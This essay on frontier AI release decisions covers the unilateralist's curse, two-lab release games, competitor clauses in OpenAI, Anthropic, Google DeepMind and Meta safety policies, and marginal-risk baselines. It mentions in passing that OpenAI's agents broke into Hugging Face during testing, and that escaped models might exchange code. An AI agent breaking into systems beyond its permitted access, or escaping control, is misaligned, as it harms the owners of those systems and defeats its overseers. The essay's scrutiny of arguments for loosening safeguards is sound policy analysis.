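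The curse does the most damage when nobody can undo the action, so it applies more clearly to an open-weight release than to a service the lab can switch off. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have released rabbits before him but hadn't. Another is *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it after four governments had each kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it did more harm than good.

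### Deferring to the group

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity as the remedy. When any one actor can go ahead alone, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to prevent the extra bad decisions the group would otherwise make.

Labs could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. But sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share. If a lab is unsure whether its training method is safe to publish, it can't ask rivals to review the method without disclosing it to them.

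A lab that cannot consult the others could discount its own optimism, because if it would be the only one to release, the others have presumably seen something that worried them. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the net benefit is above zero. If there are two actors, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, and if there are four, at least 1 standard deviation.

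*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to 15 people who must each decide whether to write a risky paper. Each person's impression of the paper is right 75% of the time. If they all act on their impressions, the chance that somebody writes a harmful paper is 99%. By the post's calculation, a careful person with a favourable impression should write the paper only about 15% of the time. That lowers the chance of a harmful paper to about 43%, but leaves an 18% chance that nobody writes a good one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so talking to the others works far better than guessing what they think.

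Labs could also keep their own opinions about a release but act on a group decision. If five labs each have a 10% chance of error, a majority vote approves a harmful release only when at least three are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen lab decide for all five would lower the risk to 10%, from 41% when each lab decides for itself. Bostrom and colleagues make this point more generally. They also describe a real case in which scientists deferred to a group decision. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together, and a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February.

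It is less clear who should vote. If only labs with a dangerous model can vote, the result leans towards release, because any lab that decided against building one due to the risk is excluded. So are the people whose hospitals and banks run on vulnerable software. A lab that plans to release its model regardless of the result arguably shouldn't have a vote. Deferring to national law avoids some of these problems but recreates the unilateralist's curse between countries. An open-weight model published legally in one country is available in all of them, so the most permissive government decides for everyone.

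### Shared errors, profits and warnings

The 41% figure assumes that the labs make separate mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong together 10% of the time. The curse would disappear, but so would the benefit of voting, since the majority would also be wrong 10% of the time. Real labs fall between these two cases because they run many of the same tests and hire each other's staff. The Center for AI Safety, for example, noted that prominent researchers had announced moves from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, observed that a majority who all take their opinion from the same guru supply only one opinion. A vote among labs would be more informative if it included testers who use different methods, such as government institutes.

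Profit is a bigger problem because it biases every lab towards release. If the hope of sales raised each lab's chance of misjudging a harmful release from 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one release would rise to 83%. A majority vote would reduce that only to 16%. Voting also can't correct a lab that knowingly releases a harmful model, because the lab hasn't made a mistake. The principle of conformity doesn't address that case either, since it is for people who already want what is best for everyone. Labs might also vote to hold back a newcomer's model because it would take their customers.

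Deferring to the group is most dangerous when a lab wants to issue a warning. Suppose one of the five labs believes that models like its own will soon let criminals break into hospitals, while the other four think an announcement would only cause alarm. If the labs voted, the first would have to stay silent even if it had run a better test. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that the group whose views count could include outsiders, many of whom might have voted for the leak, and that people may remember unilateral acts more easily when they turned out well.

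*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists more such acts, including Ignaz Semmelweis urging doctors to wash their hands and Harriet Tubman leading people out of slavery. It argues that people already conform too much and that giving them another reason to defer would slow progress. It accepts that weapons technology calls for special caution, but says well-meaning individuals contribute little to that danger. A commenter adds that many of the officials who kept quiet about the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence about the public good. The same could be true of labs that would lose sales if one of them raised the alarm.

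These objections are much stronger for warnings than for releases. An agency can discard a mistaken confidential warning, but nobody can take back the published weights of a dangerous model. A lab should therefore consider its rivals' judgement seriously before an open release, but it shouldn't need their agreement to report a danger. Requiring everyone's consent would create the curse in reverse, since a single lab that underestimated the danger could block the warning.

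### What rivals learn and lose

The first release changes what the other labs know and what they stand to gain in four ways. The calculation above leaves these out because it treats each lab's decision as separate.

When one lab releases a capability, it shows the others that the capability is possible. Even an announcement does this. A lab that had doubts can then commit money and computing power to building its own.

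A release can reveal part of a lab's method. A technical paper may describe the method openly, and published weights let rivals study the model directly. Even if the lab offers the model only as a service, rivals can collect its answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Restricting who can use a model makes distillation harder.

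When one lab releases a model, it takes customers from the other labs, so they lose sales for every month they delay their own releases out of caution. Announcing a model without selling it has a weaker effect, although customers may put off buying from a rival while they wait.

Finally, a lab's release sets a precedent for what a responsible lab does. The precedent can favour release or restraint, and it may not last. For example, few labs copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which two graduates undercut by replicating the model.

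### Reasoning models from o1 to R1

Reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, offer a historical test of how a release affects what rivals know. OpenAI released an early version of its first one, o1, in September 2024. The company showed that the model did better with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with more time to think. It published little else about the training and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

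In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining how it had rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a program could check.

Much of the idea behind o1 was available before its release, so DeepSeek may not have needed o1 to know what to build. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that GPT-4, released in 2023, could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and that this motivated the later work on reasoning models. Other labs with a model of that quality could have noticed the same thing. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. It previewed R1 that November, about ten weeks after o1's release,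 which suggests that the work was already well under way when o1 came out.

Rivals may still have learned from OpenAI's announcement how valuable the approach was. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning models and other work after the initial training on text. If he is right, learning in September 2024 that this work was effective was very valuable to a rival. But nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done if OpenAI had kept o1 secret, so nobody knows how many months rivals saved.

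It is also unclear how much DeepSeek learned directly from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of distillation, while DeepSeek later denied deliberately copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. R1 is a much clearer case of a release revealing a method, because anyone could read the paper and download the model. Within days, the platform Hugging Face had started a public project to reproduce the parts DeepSeek had not released. A lab that wants to slow its rivals should therefore worry more about publishing a paper and weights than about admitting that it has a model, particularly when others are already working on the same idea.

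### A game with two labs

A release can change a rival's incentives through its effects on customers and on norms of conduct, as a small game can illustrate. Two labs each have a new flaw-finding model, and each decides whether to release it to the public without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below are the labs' payoffs for each outcome, with lab A's first.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B releases |
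|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. A does better by releasing in both cases, so releasing is its dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both labs release and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

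Now suppose that customers, staff and officials blame a lab that releases alone, and the damage to its reputation lowers its payoff by 2. If both labs release, they share the blame and neither incurs this loss.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back as well, because 3 is more than 2. If B releases, A still prefers to release, because 1 is more than 0. Both labs holding back and both labs releasing are now stable outcomes, because neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Once one lab releases, the other's best reply is to release too, even if both were content to wait the day before. Some safety policies provide for this reply in advance through competitor clauses.

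Whether A should hold back therefore depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. Let *x* be the probability that B holds back. A expects 3*x* from holding back and 2*x* + (1 − *x*) from releasing, so it should hold back only if *x* is more than one half. A penalty of 4 would lower the required probability to a quarter. Trust is harder with more rivals. If four rivals decide independently, and one release harms a waiting lab as much as several would, each rival would have to be about 84% likely to hold back, since 0.84⁴ is roughly one half.

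A heavier penalty for releasing alone doesn't help once one lab has released, because the second lab wouldn't be releasing alone. Raising the payoff of 0 that a cautious lab gets when its rival releases would help more. Restricted access does this by letting the lab earn something while it keeps the model from the public. According to The Decoder, Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. If such sales raised the cautious lab's payoff from 0 to 1.5, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as the penalty for releasing alone remained.

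Unlike the players in the game, real labs can change their minds, respond to each other over many years and choose between several kinds of release. The game also leaves out the public, whose benefit from one lab's restraint shrinks as other labs release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this shrinking benefit by giving attackers several routes to an equivalent model, including theft, distillation and a competitor's release, and adding up the rates at which each route succeeds. In the paper's baseline, skilled attackers succeed at a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait just over a year on average. Adding a new competitor that would independently release an equal model after a year on average raises the rate to 1.95 and cuts the average wait to about six months.

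Commey chose his rates to illustrate the model and did not measure them. In his baseline, most defenders also wait longer than skilled attackers, about 1.4 years, because they have fewer ways to get a substitute. Amateur attackers have fewer still. A lab that withholds its model after a rival has sold a similar one with safeguards may therefore gain little time against a hostile state but still keep the ability from many ordinary criminals.

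### What rivals did after Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic showed that a model like Mythos Preview was possible but offered it to only about 50 organisations. Rivals both became more cautious and released more, which suggests that they were influenced by Anthropic's precedent as well as by the fear of falling behind.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it did | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
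| 14 April | OpenAI | Offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users and expanded its access programme | Restraint and competition |
| 23 April | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.5 | Competition |
| 7 May | OpenAI | Opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders | Restraint and competition |
| 22 June | OpenAI | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber | Competition for vetted users |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners | Restraint at the government's request |
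| August | OpenAI | Slowed the training of new models | Restraint after its own safety problems |
| August | Z.ai | Gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners, then published the weights | Brief restraint, then open release |
| 30 September | Google | Limited Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security experts | Restraint |
| Mid-October | Google | Sold Argon to developers and businesses worldwide | Competition |

The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* calls the first of these moves a direct response to Anthropic. The timing supports this, since OpenAI acted within a week. But *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that OpenAI had started its access programme, which vets users, in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and was already giving a limited set of organisations models with fewer restrictions.

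In April, OpenAI said it would expand access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, relying as far as possible on identity checks and other objective criteria. It wrote that it wasn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic was then choosing its partners individually, so the announcement seems to be a bid for the defenders Anthropic had left out. GPT-5.4-Cyber could also examine finished programs without their source code, which is useful for studying malicious software.

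Later that month, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, Sam Altman called Anthropic's restriction fear-based marketing in an interview and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. He accepted that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release, but said OpenAI would tend to favour wider access. On 30 April he announced that OpenAI would give GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders". La Opinión's *OpenAI hace lo mismo que criticó* (2026) accused the company of copying the restriction it had just mocked.

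The accusation is only half right. OpenAI did limit its most permissive model to vetted users, and even that version refused to steal passwords or write malware. But it planned to start with hundreds of users and soon expand to thousands, and a week earlier it had released GPT-5.5 to the public with stricter safeguards. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI was therefore selling the public a model nearly as capable in that test as the one Anthropic was still withholding.

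GPT-5.5 also shows why labs with similar models can appear to be copying each other. OpenAI released it 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, far too soon to have trained such a model from scratch. The announcement may have influenced when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 or how OpenAI described it, but it can't explain most of the model's ability.

By June the two companies were competing to supply approved defenders. OpenAI extended GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments and EU institutions, and the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos at about the same time, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026). Such competition is better for the public than a race to remove safeguards, because it brings in defenders that one company alone might have overlooked. It also creates more accounts that attackers can try to steal.

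Anthropic then put Fable 5 on sale to the public on 9 June. That fits the game's prediction that one lab's release prompts another's, but Anthropic's stated reason was its improved safeguards. The order of events doesn't show whether the safeguards, pressure from a rival's sales, or both led to the release.

The export controls that followed were a much heavier penalty than bad publicity, and they applied only to Anthropic. On 22 June, while Anthropic still could not serve foreign nationals, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it was unclear why OpenAI could go ahead. The episode must have weakened the deterrent for other labs, because a penalty encourages restraint only if a lab expects its rivals to face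 it too.

Four days later the government did restrict OpenAI. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, hours before Anthropic announced the approved return of its own restricted model. According to Gold, OpenAI told the government that this was not its "preferred long term model", so Anthropic's example explains little of OpenAI's caution here. OpenAI's slowdown in August had other causes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI wanted time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, and that it paused some training for two weeks. Meta sped up, as the headline indicates. Neither move can be attributed to Anthropic's decision in April, but Meta's suggests that one lab's caution doesn't bind the others.

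Google's restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon looks most like imitation of Anthropic. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP story in Arab News, says the cautious launch mirrored Anthropic's approach. Google had used Mythos Preview as one of Anthropic's first partners. Government pressure is a competing explanation. Google gave officials early access to Argon voluntarily, but it did so after the US government had forced a rival's models offline, and it announced the restriction a day after its chief executive signed the White House Accord.

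Google's restraint ended after two weeks, and by mid-October it was selling Argon to developers and businesses at introductory prices that would double after 30 November. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes the launch as an effort to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, during which Google had abandoned another model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. The public version has safeguards, while hundreds of vetted partners can get a version without the limits on cyber work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all adopted much the same arrangement, but none of Anthropic's rivals copied its stricter step of keeping a model like Mythos from the public for two months even with safeguards.

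Open-weight developers could not adopt that arrangement, because anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. Z.ai gave partners two weeks of early access, which resembled Anthropic's programme, but then released its model openly. Anthropic's announcement may have encouraged Z.ai to concentrate on hacking ability, and by early July another Chinese company, 360, was advertising a tool it called equivalent to Mythos. But even before Mythos existed, open-weight models were following the leading closed ones by several months, so a strong Chinese model would probably have appeared in August anyway.

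## Whether a rival's release lowers a lab's own duty

Once anyone can download a strong hacking model, a lab with an equally capable one has reason to question its own safeguards. They annoy customers and cost money to run, and a criminal who meets a refusal can go elsewhere. Suppose the lab with the flaw-finding model sells it with a filter that blocks requests for exploits, and a rival then releases a similar model without one. The lab might argue as follows:

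1. The rival's model is as good at building exploits as ours.
2. Its safeguards are weaker.
3. The attackers our filter stops can use the rival's model instead.
4. Our filter therefore prevents little harm.
5. A lab may drop a costly safeguard that prevents little harm.
6. We may therefore drop the filter.

Several large labs have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. A lab could investigate the argument's factual claims about the rival and the attackers. But the argument also makes a moral claim, that a lab may drop a safeguard that prevents little harm, and this might be false even if the lab had all its facts right.

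### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure because catastrophes are too rare to give good evidence about absolute risk.

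Whether a rival's release lowers a lab's own duty depends heavily on the baseline. The table uses invented figures for the chance that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a country's hospitals within a year.

| What attackers already have | Chance without the lab's model | Chance with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 2% | 11% | 9 points |
| Last year's models | 5% | 11% | 6 points |
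| The rival's new model | 11% | 12% | 1 point |

All three results can be correct at once. The smallest result depends on who released first. If the lab had released before its rival, its model would have added 6 points and the rival's only 1, although the two models are equally dangerous. Averaging over both orders would give each model 3.5 points.

A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this problem, and labs already use such baselines to decide which capabilities are dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release can't make a lab's model look harmless on these tests. The American state laws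 have a similar effect because they don't let a lab cite another company's model as an existing source of dangerous information.

Problems arise when a lab uses its rivals as the baseline for its safeguards. Williams and colleagues say this is unusual in other industries, and find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare systems, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The closest parallel to the labs' approach is in biology, where regulators may see little added risk in one more laboratory studying a virus that several already study. But those laboratories work under strict oversight and do not decide for themselves whether the added risk is acceptable.

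### What the clauses allow

A competitor clause lets the requirements in a lab's safety policy depend on what rival labs do. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025 took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level, the policy's two levels of dangerous capability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, after rigorously confirming the facts. It would also have to do the following:

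- judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The clause limits the damage by requiring a lab to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, so two labs with this clause could not keep undercutting each other. But if the other developer has no safeguards, a filter that stops only one attack in ten would meet the requirement.

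OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Under OpenAI's policy, an internal group judges whether a planned release has sufficient safeguards, and it must consider the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this step separately, so a rival's release could gradually lower what the group regards as sufficient.

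In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to Williams and colleagues, it removed that line in September. In the September version, Google DeepMind still says that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also allows weaker protection against theft for a model that can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. That exception is easier to defend than a general one, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when he could download a similar one.

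Other companies include the comparison in their definition of danger. Meta's policy of February 2025 counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two labs released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be critical, because each could enable the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

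### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic began in 2023 with a much narrower exception. The company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop, but only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this clause was in a footnote. Many readers therefore took the policy as a binding promise to pause whenever safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic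 did not correct them.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its models is now a recommendation.

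Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under its old policy, Anthropic planned for strong safeguards but could lower them if rivals had none. It now plans for weaker safeguards on future models and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

An appendix contains the commitments that depend on competitors. The table summarises them as of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The last row of the table covers the case that the other rows leave out, and is not from the appendix.

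| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety as far as it can tell, and delay until it does |
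| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and cannot show that it has contained the risk | No commitment to delay |

A single careless rival puts Anthropic in the last row, even if all the others are careful. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

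If the lab went ahead partly because rivals' models made its own contribution to the risk look small, and it judged the industry's total risk to be high, it would also have to explain its decision in its next Risk Report. There it would have to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

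The promises to delay are narrower than they seem, because a model is "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has dramatically accelerated progress. A model that can break into any browser doesn't qualify on that basis alone. Hacking isn't among the policy's four capability thresholds either, so the appendix gives little guidance to a lab in Anthropic's position with Mythos Preview.

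It is unclear whether any lab has relied on its clause. Williams and colleagues give no example, and Williams and Freund say only that Anthropic could have used its old clause instead of rewriting its policy. In July 2026, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, but a company that builds the comparison into its definition of a dangerous model would have nothing to announce.

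### Whether attackers would really switch

A lab that wants to rely on a rival's release has to know what the rival's model can do, and it may not even know what its own can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stricter safeguards because it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Rivals' public claims are even less reliable, because companies may exaggerate and use tests whose results others cannot compare. Results can also vary between tests. GLM-5.3 built nearly as many exploits as Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests, while Epoch AI's general measure put it level with older models. A lab looking for an excuse could have cited only the first result.

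Safeguards are harder to compare than capabilities. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers reveal little about how its use is monitored. Williams and colleagues add that labs seem to lack rigorous ways of testing their own safeguards, and may tend to overrate them and underrate everyone else's. Suppose a lab judges a rival's capabilities, the rival's safeguards and what attackers will do, and is right about each 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will be right about all three only 51% of the time.

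Open-weight models are the easiest to judge, because anyone can test them and remove their safeguards. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2, an open-weight model, for mentioning no safety testing before release. It warned that this strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners too, on the reasoning that one more dangerous model would make little difference. But it said V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. If so, V3.2's release gave a lab with a stronger model no excuse to cut corners.

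Even if the rival's model is as capable and less protected, attackers might not use it. Williams and colleagues say the risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. They doubt that attackers always know about it or can always switch, and they think a second model would probably help.

The harm a lab's restraint prevents depends heavily on how many people would switch to the rival's model. Suppose the lab's filter stops 900 people a year who want exploits. If 70% of them switch and do just as much damage, the filter still prevents 270 attacks. If 95% switch, it prevents 45, and whether that is "little harm" depends on whom those 45 people would have attacked. The people who give up are probably the less skilled ones, because an open-weight model needs powerful hardware and some knowledge to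 set up, while a well-known chat service needs only an account. Commey's model of substitutes also suggests that a lab's restraint delays amateurs more than skilled attackers.

A lab can make it easier for attackers to switch to a rival's model by drawing attention to that model. If OpenAI used its clause on rival releases, it would have to acknowledge publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards because another developer had a dangerous and poorly protected model. That would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since attackers would learn which model to try. OpenAI could leave out the developer's name, but then outsiders could not check the claim.

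If the lab removes its filter, attackers could also combine the two models. An attacker might use the rival's model to plan a break-in and write the malware, then use the lab's model to build the one exploit that the rival's could not. The attack might then succeed even if neither model would have been enough alone.

Many harms involve no attacker. A model that gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user does more damage as more people use it, whatever other companies sell. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across labs. Williams and colleagues note that if one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double the probability, and models that escaped might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. Other labs' safeguards did not reduce the harm when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

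A rival's release therefore gives a lab reason to reconsider particular safeguards, but not its whole policy. That reason is strongest for protection against theft, when an equally capable model is free to download. It is much weaker for a filter that stops amateurs, and the release gives the lab no reason to relax its monitoring of its own agents.

### Two ways for standards to fall

Williams and colleagues warn that competitor clauses could lower standards across the industry even if every lab judged its rivals correctly. One careless release might lead several labs to relax their safeguards within weeks to avoid losing customers, and the least responsible developer would then set the standard for everyone. As in the game with two labs, each lab would only be making its best reply to the others' choices.

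Standards could also fall gradually, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. Suppose six labs each relax one safeguard, and each change raises the total risk by 5%, which the lab making it considers small. Together, the six changes raise the total risk by 34%. If every lab does this twice, the total rises by about 80%, although no single decision looked reckless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

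OpenAI's conditions protect better against the sudden fall than the gradual one. They stop the company from matching a rival that has no safeguards, but they apply to each change separately, and the baseline moves after every change. OpenAI could fix this by also measuring the total increase in risk since a fixed past year, as it already does for its capability thresholds. A regulator or another outside body would probably have to act on the result, since no single lab would have caused most of the increase.

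Policies that depend on competitors can also raise standards. Under its appendix, Anthropic must try to match a rival's better safeguard if it has evidence of the safeguard and the cost is similar. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top". The rule works only if the rival lets others see what it does. The strictest commitment requires strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier, so a secretive lab could block the improvement as easily as a careless one.

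### The fear of handing over the lead

Labs reply that strict safeguards at one company could make everyone less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks that if a lab paused, some companies close behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expects a lab that stopped alone in the present political climate to look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks a lab's proposal that everyone slow down is more credible if the lab is still in a position to win.

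Anthropic also objected that its old promise gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A policy that discourages honest assessment can leave the public worse informed than a less demanding one.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the footnote, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

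The reply is persuasive against a promise to stop for years while a company builds defences against hostile states, but it is a much weaker reason to remove a filter. A lab that blocks requests for exploits loses some sales but can keep training new models. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable with blunt restrictions on security work and still competes with other labs. Short pauses seem feasible too, since OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and still began selling GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards.

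The reply also assumes that the lab in front is more careful than the ones that would overtake it. Staff at every leading lab can believe this about their own lab, and if they all act on it, none slows down. An outside reviewer could test the belief, but Anthropic promises an outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and the company has heavily redacted the public Risk Report, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Williams and Freund conclude from Anthropic's own reasoning that if no lab can be careful alone, the company should push harder for regulation that binds all of them.

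### When the harm would have happened anyway

If the lab is right that every attacker its filter stops goes straight to the rival and succeeds, dropping the filter would make no difference to the victims. Whether the lab may drop it is then a question about overdetermined harm, which is harm with more causes than were needed to produce it.

Williams and colleagues discuss a worker who works without protection in five asbestos mines over his career. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked in its mine, because he worked in four others. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and by that test none of the five companies caused the illness. Courts in some jurisdictions abandon the test in such cases and hold every company liable.

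Those courts have the better answer. It would be absurd if a company could escape blame for failing to protect its workers because other companies had also failed, or if a worker had a weaker claim after five failures than after two. The courts' answer also holds even though no single mine was indispensable. Any two of the mines together would have been enough to cause the illness, but one alone would not. Every mine belongs to such a pair, so each one contributed.

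AI misuse differs from this case in a way that partly helps the lab. The worker was exposed at all five mines, but an attacker who uses only the rival's model gets nothing from the lab. If the lab dropped its filter, some attackers would use its model, and it would contribute to attacks it otherwise had no part in, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Most people would think this matters. A shopkeeper shouldn't sell a knife to a customer who says he wants it to stab his neighbour, even if the shop next door will.

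The lab doesn't have to keep every safeguard forever. A crude filter also stops defenders who need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. If, after a rival's release, the filter protects nobody and keeps thousands of people from repairing their software, the lab can't justify it merely by wanting no part in an attack. It would then have good reason to loosen the filter for ordinary security work. But it should keep its account checks, its monitoring and its power to close accounts, because the rival's release doesn't excuse serving a customer the lab has good reason to suspect.

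A lab that excuses itself by citing a rival's carelessness should also try to end that carelessness. If both companies had good filters, attackers could not simply switch to the less careful one. Anthropic's duty to report its efforts to encourage regulation fits this reasoning. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. It should require this, at least when the rival sells access through a service. After an open-weight release, the danger remains because people will keep their copies.

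The lab may also face legal trouble. Williams and colleagues suggest that its liability could be greater if it recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later weakened that safeguard because of a competitor. It could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the harm. They do not offer a full legal analysis, and courts have less experience with AI models than with older hazards such as asbestos.

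### What the Fable 5 jailbreak added

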